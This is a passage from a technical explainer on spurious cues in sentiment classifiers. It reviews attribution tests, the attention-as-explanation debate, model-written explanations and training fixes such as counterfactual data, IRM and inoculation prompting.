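The theorem leaves several options open. Attribution methods correctly describe how linear models behave, and a gradient is reliable for a small enough change to the input. A user can also skip attribution and run the model repeatedly on changed inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that if the output can't change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs would detect reliance on ten features at least 90% of the time with no false alarms. Testing a single known cue in text takes far fewer runs. Comparing predictions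 for 400 reviews with and without their typed ratings takes 800 runs and directly measures the effect of deleting the ratings.

### Planting a cue and looking for it

Deletion tests have no answer key, because nobody knows beforehand which words a neural network uses. Bastings and colleagues created one by planting cues in SST-2, IMDb and a collection of toxic comments. They made up new symbols, inserted them into copies of existing texts and set the labels by a rule. The copies enlarged each dataset by 20%. There were three rules:

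- **Single symbol:** one symbol means positive and another means negative.
- **Symbol in context:** the symbols determine the label only if a further symbol is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** two symbols appear together, and whichever comes first determines the label.

On new texts with planted cues, a model trained on the enlarged data was nearly 100% accurate, while a model trained on the original data was 50% accurate. The cues must therefore have determined the first model's predictions. On ordinary test texts, training on the enlarged data lowered accuracy by no more than 0.6 points on average, so the usual test score would not have revealed the model's reliance on the cues.

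The researchers then measured the share of planted symbols that each method ranked at the top. The table gives the IMDb percentages for a single symbol, a symbol in context and an ordered pair, in that order. The LSTM is the same type of model as the Bi-LSTM that Kaushik and colleagues tested.

| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 100 / 50 / 52 | 99 / 87 / 96 |
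| Gradient, average of the vector | 25 / 27 / 20 | 41 / 38 / 41 |
| Gradient multiplied by the word's vector | 100 / 35 / 81 | 59 / 35 / 50 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 99 / 67 / 80 | 59 / 35 / 50 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 100 / 66 / 80 | 99 / 77 / 71 |

The best method for BERT was one of the worst for the LSTM when a cue had two symbols. Methods that did well on single-symbol cues also did not reliably do well on harder ones. For the LSTM, multiplying the gradient by the word's vector found all the symbols in single-symbol cues but only 35% of symbols in context.

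Small choices in how a method was applied mattered as much as the method itself. With BERT, using the length of the gradient found 99% of single symbols, while using its average found 41%. According to Bastings and colleagues, Pezeshkpour and colleagues had used the average. Ebert and colleagues used the length, and this difference may help explain why gradients did so much better at revealing typed ratings in the second experiment. The choice of placeholder for deleted words also matters. On SST-2 with BERT, LIME found 88% of symbols in context when it replaced deleted words with the placeholder for unknown words, but 62% when it used the placeholder from BERT's pretraining.

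For BERT and simple combinations of words, this is good evidence for using the length of the gradient. But each result comes from a single training run, so small differences between methods mean little. The planted symbols also always determine the label, so a method that finds them may miss a weaker cue such as "Spielberg", which only makes praise more likely.

### Cues that nobody suspects

Every text in that test contained a cue the model relied on, so the test couldn't reveal false alarms. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, looked for false alarms in image classifiers. They trained some models to rely on a planted cue, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray, and confirmed that others ignored it. They then scored how closely each explanation matched one that highlighted only the tag, where 1 is a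 perfect match.

For X-rays of hands, gradient explanations averaged 0.65 when the model relied on the tag and 0.56 when it didn't. For photographs of dogs, the figures were 0.71 and 0.76. A highlighted tag was therefore weak evidence that the model used it. All the attribution methods also worked poorly with a blurred background, which is harder to notice than a tag.

The researchers then asked 200 people whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They told some of them that the model might rely on spurious cues. The table shows the median answers.

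| Explanation shown | Sound model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Cue-reliant model, not warned | Cue-reliant model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Gradients averaged over noisy copies | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Dependence on named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people who had not been warned more cautious about the cue-reliant model, but their ratings only reached the midpoint of the scale. People who saw influential training images gave the sound model the same rating. Only the warned group that saw scores for named concepts rejected the cue-reliant model, and that method requires someone to name the suspected cue first.

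*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and proposes a common way to compare all types of explanation when the cue is unknown, though its title claims only that some of them may be effective. Cues may also be easier to spot in text than in images, because people can recognise the meaning of a highlighted word. For example, when Ebert and colleagues grouped explanations of a toxicity classifier, the unexpected cue "redirect talk:" stood out.

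### Does attention show which words mattered?

Some neural networks have a component called attention, which gives each word a weight. The network combines the words' vectors in proportion to these weights, which add up to 1, so the weights look like an explanation of its prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested, mainly in LSTMs, whether the weights show which words a prediction depends on.

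The first test compared the attention weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. On IMDb, τ averaged 0.37 for gradients and about 0.30 for deletion. A τ of 0.37 means that the two rankings put about 68% of word pairs in the same order, if there are no ties. In a simpler network that did not read the words in sequence, τ was about 0.65.

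Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the network fixed. For one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and an alternative set emphasised "was", but the network gave a 1% probability of a positive label with both. They conclude that the weights can't be used to show that "waste" was responsible for the prediction.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accept the comparison with gradients but reject the argument from alternative weights. The network computes its attention weights with a component trained together with its other components. Jain and Wallace chose alternative weights separately for each review, so no trained model had produced them. The average IMDb review in their data has 179 words, so it is unsurprising that many different weightings lead to the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue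 that attention can provide one valid explanation without being the only one.

Researchers tested whether a model's attention weights contain useful information by giving them to a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours. They compared these weights with those of a second model, trained to make similar predictions using different attention. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of the network's positive labels that are correct with the share of positive texts it finds.

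| Source of the weights | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 81.2 | 86.3 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 81.7 | 88.8 |
| Original model | 82.4 | 90.5 |
| Model trained to use different attention | 59.2 | 70.0 |

The original weights helped the most and the alternative ones hurt performance badly, so the two sets weren't equally informative. But on SST, the original weights were only 1.2 points better than equal weights, so attention can explain little of the performance there.

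The two papers address different questions. Wiegreffe and Pinter show that attention contains information about which words are useful, but that doesn't establish how a prediction would change if "waste" were missing. Attention can also hide a cue, since *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) describes a method for training models to give little attention to words they demonstrably rely on. It also notes that the dispute mostly concerns networks with a single attention component. BERT has attention components in every layer, so its weights are harder to interpret as a single ranking of words.

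### Looking for sentiment inside a model

Researchers can also examine the vectors a model computes between its input and its output. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that, in several models, a single direction in these vectors captures most of the difference between positive and negative text. To test whether a model uses a direction, one can remove it. If h is the model's vector at some word and d is the direction, scaled to length 1, then

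h without the direction = h − (h · d) d

where h · d measures how far h points along d. Removing the sentiment direction cost the models 76% of their above-chance accuracy on film sentences. A model that labelled 90% of a balanced test set correctly would fall to about 60%.

Removing the direction only at commas caused almost half of this loss. The models evidently store the sentiment of earlier words at positions that have none of their own, including punctuation and names. This complicates the search for spurious cues. If the vector at "Spielberg" points in the positive direction, the model may treat the name itself as positive, or it may have stored the praise from "a wonderful film by" there. To find out which, a developer can change the name and keep the rest of the sentence.

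Other ways of reading internal vectors give weaker evidence because they don't change anything. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as genre, from a model's vectors. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, point out that a probe can succeed even if the model ignores the property. They also discuss sparse autoencoders, which break vectors into many features that people then try to name. Different random seeds produce different features, and on some tests random versions did as well as trained ones.

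### Explanations that models write themselves

A prompted model can explain its label in words, for example "The reviewer calls the plot dull." Because it learned to write plausible text, its explanation may be fluent even if the model chose the label for another reason.

*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between the plausibility and faithfulness of models' explanations on both of its tasks, which involved common sense and whether one sentence follows from another. It measured plausibility by having GPT-4o rate how good the explanations were, and estimated faithfulness by activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another. However, the sample was small, and larger and instruction-trained models tended to produce better explanations. A correlation between models also doesn't show that the more convincing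 of two explanations by the same model is the more faithful one.

A developer can test a written explanation by changing the review. If the explanation cites "dull" as the reason for a negative label, replacing the word with "gripping" should make that label less likely. This test can't reveal cues the explanation leaves out, so the developer also needs to change a suspected cue and check whether the explanations mention it. If changing the typed rating flips the label of 50 reviews but only 20 of their explanations mention the rating, the other 30 leave out something the label depended on.

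None of these tests measures faithfulness directly. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, each relies on its own assumptions, and their conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

### Models built to be interpretable

Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs argue that the underlying problem is how developers train models. Ordinary training rewards correct predictions, but it doesn't reward responding sensibly to missing words or computing with concepts that people can name. The researchers therefore build both requirements into the training of their own language model, Steerling-8B.

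The model learns to restore words hidden behind a placeholder, so texts with missing words are a normal part of its training. Before the output, it passes information through a layer of labelled concepts, from a library of more than 33,000. The score of each possible output word is an exact sum:

score = contributions of the concepts + unexplained remainder

A developer can reduce a concept's contribution and see how the output changes. According to Madsen and colleagues, the model's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. They also report that the overhead of the concept layer doesn't grow as models get larger. These results come from the model's own developers and concern language models in general, not sentiment classification.

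The concepts' contributions add up exactly to the classifier's output, but a concept's name may not describe everything it responds to. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. In a review classifier, a concept labelled "praise" could similarly respond to Spielberg's name. The contribution reported for "praise" would be correct, but the developer would not learn that the name had affected it. Jacovi and Goldberg had already warned in 2020 that inherent interpretability is only a claim until someone tests it by the same standards as any other explanation.

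The weights of a logistic regression model explain its predictions exactly, but people still have to look for its failures. The model still learns a positive weight for the name "Spielberg", and someone has to find that weight among tens of thousands and recognise it as a problem.

Explaining models after training is practical because it works with the models people already use. Developers can't retrain a commercial model to add a concept layer, but they can change its input and compare the outputs. The correction by Sridhar and colleagues needs only the output scores. Bilodeau and colleagues have also shown that the theorem against common attribution methods doesn't apply to repeated queries. A developer who suspects that a model relies on a specific cue, such as typed ratings, can test this directly by changing the cue, with either kind of model. An interpretable model would be most valuable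 for finding cues that nobody suspects, but Madsen and colleagues' scaling results don't test that.

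## Do larger models or different training methods remove the failures?

Larger models avoid some failures because they have learned from more varied text, but they can still learn a misleading cue if it always appears with the same label in the reviews used for fine-tuning. Several training methods reduce reliance on such cues. Most of them also lower accuracy somewhat on reviews like those in the training data, and some work only if the developer already knows what the cue is.

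### What pretraining adds

Pretraining on varied text probably helps explain why BERT lost far less accuracy than the linear models on Kaushik and colleagues' reversed reviews. But it can't resolve an ambiguity in the developer's labels. Suppose every favourable restaurant review in a training set mentions the room and no unfavourable one does. A model could then label every training review correctly either by using the opinion or by only checking whether the review mentions the room. Pretraining may make the opinion easier to learn, but a model that relies on mentions of the room would still fit the labels.

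A prompted model avoids this problem if the developer gives it no labelled examples, but its answers can still depend on irrelevant features of the prompt, such as grammar. To test whether model size protects against this, *Learning the Wrong Lessons* fine-tuned three sizes of the open model OLMo-2 on facts about people, places, organisations and creative works. Each type of fact, such as the country a place is in, had its own sentence pattern, defined by the order of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. The researchers then put facts into patterns that belonged to other types, or kept the pattern and replaced words with their opposites.

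| Model size | Usual pattern | Another type's pattern | Usual pattern, opposite words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 93% | 42% | 90% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 51% | 90% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 40% | 93% |

The largest model lost as much accuracy as the smallest when the pattern changed. It also gave the trained answer almost as often when the sentence no longer meant the same thing. Accuracy on reworded sentences about the same type of fact did improve with size, from 53% to 84%. The researchers deliberately tied each pattern to one type of fact, so the experiment shows that larger models can learn such a connection but doesn't measure how often they learn one from ordinary text.

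The same paper's sentiment results are weaker evidence than the large drops suggest. GPT-4o's accuracy on tweets fell from 69% to 36%, but the researchers didn't know which prompts it had seen in training. They counted a prompt as familiar for a tweet if the model labelled the tweet correctly with it, and as unfamiliar otherwise. They then replaced words in both groups of prompts with synonyms. Prompts that had just worked would tend to do better in this comparison even if the model had learned nothing about grammar.

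The samples also seem to have been small. GPT-4o's four published scores for familiar prompts are all multiples of 1/16, and those for unfamiliar prompts are all multiples of 1/14. If it was tested on only 16 familiar and 14 unfamiliar prompts, the drop could be due to chance. The 3-point drop for Llama-4-Maverick came from a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. On tweets, it scored 33% with both groups of prompts, about what guessing among three labels would give. The researchers call the GPT-4o and Llama-4 results speculative because they could not confirm that either model had trained on the supposedly familiar prompts.

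### Restaurant reviews where ambiance means praise

Fine-tuning on narrow data gives a more direct test. Africa and Mani (2026) used CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews annotated with the topics each one mentions, in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They kept favourable reviews that mentioned ambiance and unfavourable ones that didn't, which left 4,038. They fine-tuned open language models on half of these to rate a review's sentiment from 0 to 4, and reserved the other half for later training.

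The test consisted of 4,279 reviews that broke the pattern, such as complaints about a noisy room and praise that mentioned only the food. After fine-tuning, the models followed the ambiance rule on 40.3% of these reviews on average. Following the rule here always gives a wrong rating, so the models rated at most about 60% correctly. Some of the errors would probably have occurred even without the rule, since lukewarm reviews are easy to misclassify.

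A model that used only the ambiance cue would have followed the rule every time. These models evidently kept much of their ability to read opinions, but they also learned the rule. An ordinary test set, filtered the same way as the training reviews, could not have revealed the problem because the rule gives the correct label for every review in it.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Africa and Mani then tried to change the models' behaviour with consistency training, which rewards a model for giving similar answers to related inputs or across repeated attempts. It is appealing because it needs no new labels. In five of the seven methods they tested, the model generates answers to new reviews, a procedure selects or improves some of those answers, and the model trains on the result. For example, one method selects the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, and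 in another, the model revises its first draft.

These five methods had no systematic effect on the ambiance rule. The average change in how often models followed it ranged from a fall of 3.9 percentage points to a rise of 2.5, depending on the method, and the rate fell in about half of the individual runs. This is unsurprising, because a model that gives every complaint about ambiance a high rating is already consistent, so training it on its own ratings supplies no evidence that they are wrong.

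The other two methods use pairs of prompts, one with a misleading cue and one without. One method trains the model to give the same output for both prompts, and the other trains it to compute similar internal vectors. Matching outputs reduced rule-following by 13.2 points on average, and rule-following fell in 14 of 20 runs. Matching vectors increased it by 9.5 points on average, and it fell in only 6 of 20 runs. Either count could be due to chance, since 20 coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 14 to 6 about 12% of the time.

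Both methods also seem to have damaged the models. Across all the behaviours in the study, models trained with these methods averaged 26% to 28% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. Models trained with the other five methods averaged about 52%. A model that has lost its general abilities may follow the ambiance rule less often simply because its answers have become more random.

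One result suggested that model size might matter. In models with 70 billion parameters, the first five methods reduced rule-following in nine of ten runs, by 25.5 points on average. But the ten runs started from only two fine-tuned models, each trained with a single random seed, so they are much weaker evidence than ten independent experiments.

### Adding edited reviews to the training data

When workers edit reviews to reverse their sentiment, the words they leave alone appear under both labels. This provides evidence that consistency training lacks, so the developer doesn't have to name the cue in advance.

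The main cost is labour. At five minutes per review, editing the 1,707 training reviews used by Kaushik and colleagues takes about 142 hours. De Raedt, Godin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustifying Sentiment Classification by Maximally Exploiting Few Counterfactuals*, tried to get most of the benefit from 16 edited reviews, or about 80 minutes of work. They used a pretrained network to turn each review into a vector. For positive reviews that workers had made negative, they calculated the average difference between the edited and original vectors. They then added this difference to the vectors of other positive reviews and labelled the results negative:

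artificial negative = vector of a positive review + average of (edited vector − original vector)

They created artificial positives in the same way and trained a logistic regression on all the vectors. The table gives accuracy with two pretrained networks, both based on RoBERTa-large. "Other sources" is the average for Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets.

| Training data | Original IMDb | Reversed IMDb | Other sources |
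|---|---|---|---|
| 3,400 originals | 89.6 / 90.7 | 75.7 / 78.8 | 74.6 / 80.6 |
| 16 originals and 16 hand edits | 81.5 / 86.9 | 80.9 / 77.9 | 77.5 / 83.9 |
| 1,700 originals, 16 hand edits and about 1,700 artificial vectors | 86.2 / 88.1 | 84.6 / 85.6 | 78.0 / 83.0 |
| 1,700 originals and about 1,700 automatic edits | 83.0 / 85.7 | 85.7 / 89.8 | 76.5 / 75.6 |

Compared with training on 3,400 ordinary reviews, training with the artificial vectors raised accuracy on other sources by 3.4 and 2.4 points and lowered it on original reviews by 3.4 and 2.6. The gain on other sources required the hand edits. When De Raedt and colleagues replaced these edits with the average difference between ordinary positive and negative reviews, accuracy on other sources was slightly lower than with the 3,400 ordinary reviews. That difference includes everything that distinguishes the two groups, such as genre,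 whereas an edited review differs from its original mainly in the opinion.

In the second row, 32 reviews gave better results on other sources than 3,400 did with one of the networks, although the score had a spread of 4.2 points. A large pretrained network apparently represents sentiment so well that a few pairs can be enough to locate it, and the classifier may mostly learn about films from thousands more film reviews.

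The last row uses a method that Wang and Culotta published in 2021, which identifies words that express an opinion and reverses them using a list of sentiment words. It achieved the highest accuracy on reversed reviews with both networks, but with one of them it did five points worse on other sources than training on originals alone. This was the best of three versions, and it required someone to mark the sentiment words in a vocabulary of 2,388. With both networks, the versions that needed less human work did worse on other sources than ordinary training. A good score on reversed reviews therefore doesn't guarantee that a classifier will do well on other sources.

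Joshi and He (2022) argue in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that such gains are uneven partly because editors change only some of the features that matter. If a worker turns "A masterpiece, beautifully shot" into "A disaster, beautifully shot", then "beautifully" appears with both labels, and a linear model learns to ignore it just as it learns to ignore "horror". But the word is still useful evidence in a restaurant review that describes the food as "beautifully cooked". Kaushik and colleagues' data suggest that such partial edits are common, since two workers editing the same review mostly changed different parts of it.

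Using several editors per review might reduce this problem, because one may change a word that another left alone, but it would also multiply the cost. The automatic vectors save labour but don't solve the problem, because they all depend on the differences that the 16 edits happen to contain.

### Balancing the data

If the developer already knows the cue, balancing its labels takes less work than editing reviews. Of the 250 imagined reviews that mention Spielberg, 172 are positive and 78 negative. The developer can equalize the two groups by removing 94 of the positive reviews, which is less than 0.2% of the collection, or keep every review and multiply the loss on the negative Spielberg reviews by 2.2.

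Either change also affects other words in the same reviews. If many of the complaints about Spielberg concern war films, giving those complaints more weight makes "war" look more negative. The developer can balance "war" too, but that will disturb the balance of other words. Balancing every pair of words is impractical, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 1.25 billion pairs. As Schwartz and Stanovsky argue, balancing every combination would eventually remove the information the model needs to learn sentiment. A developer should therefore balance only cues already judged spurious and leave words such as "amazing" alone.

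Balancing also requires some examples that go against the pattern. In the filtered restaurant reviews, no complaint mentions ambiance, so the developer has no such examples to give more weight to and would have to collect or write them.

Grunenwald and colleagues describe two methods that automatically select which reviews to emphasise. Group DRO minimises the loss on whichever group of examples the model handles worst, but someone has to label the groups first. JTT ("just train twice") needs no groups. It trains a model, finds the training examples it gets wrong, and gives them more weight in a second round. Those examples would include complaints about Spielberg films, but also reviews with the wrong label. Wrong labels may account for a large share of an accurate model's errors, so JTT might give more weight to many mislabelled reviews along with the useful exceptions.

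### Penalising cues whose strength varies

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) doesn't need a list of cues either. It uses training data from several sources and looks for features that let one classifier be the best possible for every source. For example, "dull" signals a complaint on most websites, whereas a director's name may be strongly associated with praise on one site and only weakly on another.

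Finding such features exactly is too hard computationally, so Grunenwald and colleagues use a common approximation. The model minimises the sum, over all sources, of

average loss + λ × (slope of the loss with respect to w)²

where w is a number that multiplies all of the model's scores and is fixed at 1. If the slope is zero for a source, making the scores slightly larger or smaller would not improve the model there. The developer chooses λ, which sets how heavily training penalises a slope that isn't zero.

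Suppose the only evidence is a cue that points to the correct label in 70% of reviews from one source and 90% from another. The ideal score is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, for the first source and log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, for the second. Ordinary training on equal numbers of both settles on 1.39, which is too confident for the first source and not confident enough for the second. At that score, the slopes are +0.14 and −0.14, and with λ at 100 the penalties add up to 3.8, far more than the combined loss of 1.0. The sum of loss and penalties is lowest at a score of about 0.015, so the model almost ignores the cue. A word with the same ideal score for both sources would incur no penalty at that score.

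Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRM on three tasks other than sentiment: judging whether a book review is helpful, identifying which section a news article belongs to, and telling thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions. For each task, they created cues using the three processes described earlier. Each cue was stronger in one training source than in the other, and its meaning was reversed in the final test. The table shows accuracy on the book reviews.

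| How the cue arose | Ordinary training, familiar data | IRM, familiar data | Ordinary training, cue reversed | IRM, cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label generates the cue | 81.4 | 75.8 | 11.7 | 67.2 |
| Hidden common cause | 86.9 | 83.3 | 50.1 | 63.8 |
| Selection of the sample | 84.3 | 78.8 | 54.4 | 72.1 |

Across all nine combinations of task and process, IRM gained 6.9 to 58.1 points when the cue reversed and lost 2.2 to 11.7 on familiar data. In the third row, the misleading cue was sentiment, which shows that a word can be a genuine cue for one task and a spurious one for another. The researchers selected training data in which most helpful reviews had high star ratings and most unhelpful ones had low ratings, then tested on helpful complaints and unhelpful praise.

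Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the cue reverses. In the first row, IRM loses 5.6 points on familiar reviews and gains 55.5 on reversed ones, so it would produce a net gain if more than about 9% of incoming reviews were like the reversed set. In the other two rows, the break-even point is between 20% and 25%. Real shifts are usually milder than a complete reversal, which would reduce the gain.

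The experiment also simplifies the usual training process. Grunenwald and colleagues froze DistilBERT, the network that turned each text into a vector, and trained only a linear layer on top of it. They did this to isolate the effect of the penalty, and they warn that IRM may behave differently when all the weights can change, because a large model can satisfy the penalty without generalising better. The cue in the first two rows was also artificial, made by inserting words such as "moon" and "sun" throughout the reviews.

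IRM doesn't require anyone to identify the cue, but it needs sources in which the cue's strength differs. If the strength is the same everywhere, IRM can't distinguish the cue from a genuine one and has no advantage over ordinary training. Grouping reviews by website or year may not produce groups that differ in this way. Grunenwald and colleagues report that IRM gave no consistent benefit on the WILDS benchmarks, where groups occurred naturally. In the filtered restaurant reviews, the ambiance rule holds without exception, so no division into groups would help.

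### Actor names in film reviews

Grunenwald and colleagues also tested IRM on sentiment in IMDb reviews. In 5% of the training reviews, they replaced actors' names with "Morgan Freeman" if the review was positive and "Adam Sandler" if it was negative. This pairing always held in one training source and held 85% of the time in the other. They tested on three versions of each review: the original, one naming the actor paired with its sentiment, and one naming the other actor.

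The classifier trained in the ordinary way got 75.9% of the original reviews right, 87.0% with the matching actor and 57.4% with the misleading one. With λ at 100, IRM got 71.6% of the original reviews right, 72.6% with the matching actor and 67.1% with the misleading one. IRM made the model much less sensitive to the names but lowered its accuracy on the original reviews by 4.3 points.

The next table shows the results at different penalties. The last two columns show how many points accuracy fell when the misleading actor was added.

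| λ | Accuracy over all three versions | Fall on complaints, Freeman added | Fall on praise, Sandler added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.9% | 22.1 | 15.1 |
| 10 | 74.5% | 17.9 | 11.4 |
| 50 | 73.2% | 13.4 | 3.1 |
| 75 | 72.6% | 12.4 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 70.4% | 14.8 | −5.1 |

At the strongest penalty (λ = 100), adding Sandler's name to praise raised accuracy by 5.1 points, so the model had begun to treat the name as evidence of a favourable review. The average fall in the last row, 4.9 points, is the lowest in the table because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If direction is ignored, a misleading name changes accuracy by an average of about 10 points at λ = 100 and 6 points at λ = 75. The model was both less accurate and more sensitive to names at λ = 100 than at λ = 75, the next strongest penalty.

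Grunenwald and colleagues suggest that pretraining may have given the two names different associations, so the same penalty affected them unequally. The best penalty setting also depended on how common the cue was. When a quarter of the training reviews contained one of the names, a penalty of 50 raised overall accuracy from 71.7% to 72.8% and cut the average fall from 29.1 to 11.5 points.

A developer who chose λ by accuracy on familiar reviews would probably choose no penalty, since ordinary training scored highest there. To choose it well, the developer would need to test how much the model relies on the cue, and would therefore need to know what the cue is. The classifier was also weak by current standards. It scored about 76% on unmodified reviews, compared with 93% for a fully fine-tuned BERT, and a model that detects opinions better might rely less on the names to begin with.

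### Stating the unwanted rule in the prompt

Changing the instructions during training can reduce reliance on a known cue even when every training review supports it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on restaurant reviews filtered the same way as those of Africa and Mani. Each prompt also listed the topics the review mentioned, which made the ambiance rule easier to learn. In the version with inoculation, the researchers added a sentence such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews" to the training prompts and removed it before testing.

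The idea is that the instruction already makes the model favour reviews that mention ambiance, so training has less reason to change the weights to produce that behaviour. Wichers and colleagues express this with a rough formula:

change in reliance without the instruction = k × (reliance that the training data reward − reliance that the instruction already produces)

The value k measures how well the effect of training carries over from prompts with the instruction to prompts without it. Suppose the model's reliance on ambiance is 10 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the training data reward a level of 90. Ordinary fine-tuning would raise its reliance to 90. If the instruction alone produces a level of 70, training adds only the remaining 20. When k is 1, all of that increase carries over, so reliance without the instruction rises from 10 to 30.

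On reviews that broke the ambiance rule, the best instruction restored most of the accuracy the model had lost by training on filtered data. These results are averages over at least ten training runs. Inoculation also did significantly better than the alternatives when food was the misleading topic and the prompts didn't list topics. Telling the model at test time to consider every rating, regardless of topic, made little difference.

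The instruction had to describe the actual cue. Sentences about food or shoe size worked much worse for the ambiance rule, so the benefit didn't come just from using different prompts in training and testing. Instructions that named the ambiance category explicitly also did better than vaguer ones. Developers can compare candidate instructions before training by measuring how strongly each one makes the model rely on ambiance. Across the instructions in this experiment, that measure had a correlation of 0.90 with accuracy after training. These measurements also show that a misleading sentence in a prompt can make a language model rely on an irrelevant topic without any fine-tuning.

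Inoculation requires the developer to know the unwanted rule before training, so it can't protect against a cue that nobody has noticed. Being wrong about the rule seems to do little harm, since adding the instruction to unfiltered reviews did not significantly reduce accuracy. As a side effect, when the test prompt included an instruction to favour reviews that mention ambiance, the inoculated model did so more than a model trained without inoculation. A company that writes its own prompts can leave that instruction out.

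A cue is harder to deal with when it overlaps with what the model is supposed to learn. In a separate experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on responses that were both empathetic and playful, and used an instruction to be playful, hoping the model would learn only the empathy. It learned neither, apparently because playful responses tend to be empathetic too. An instruction about typed ratings might have the same problem. Reviews that contain "8/10" tend to be favourable, so if the model is told to give them higher scores, training might teach it less about the words of praise around the rating.
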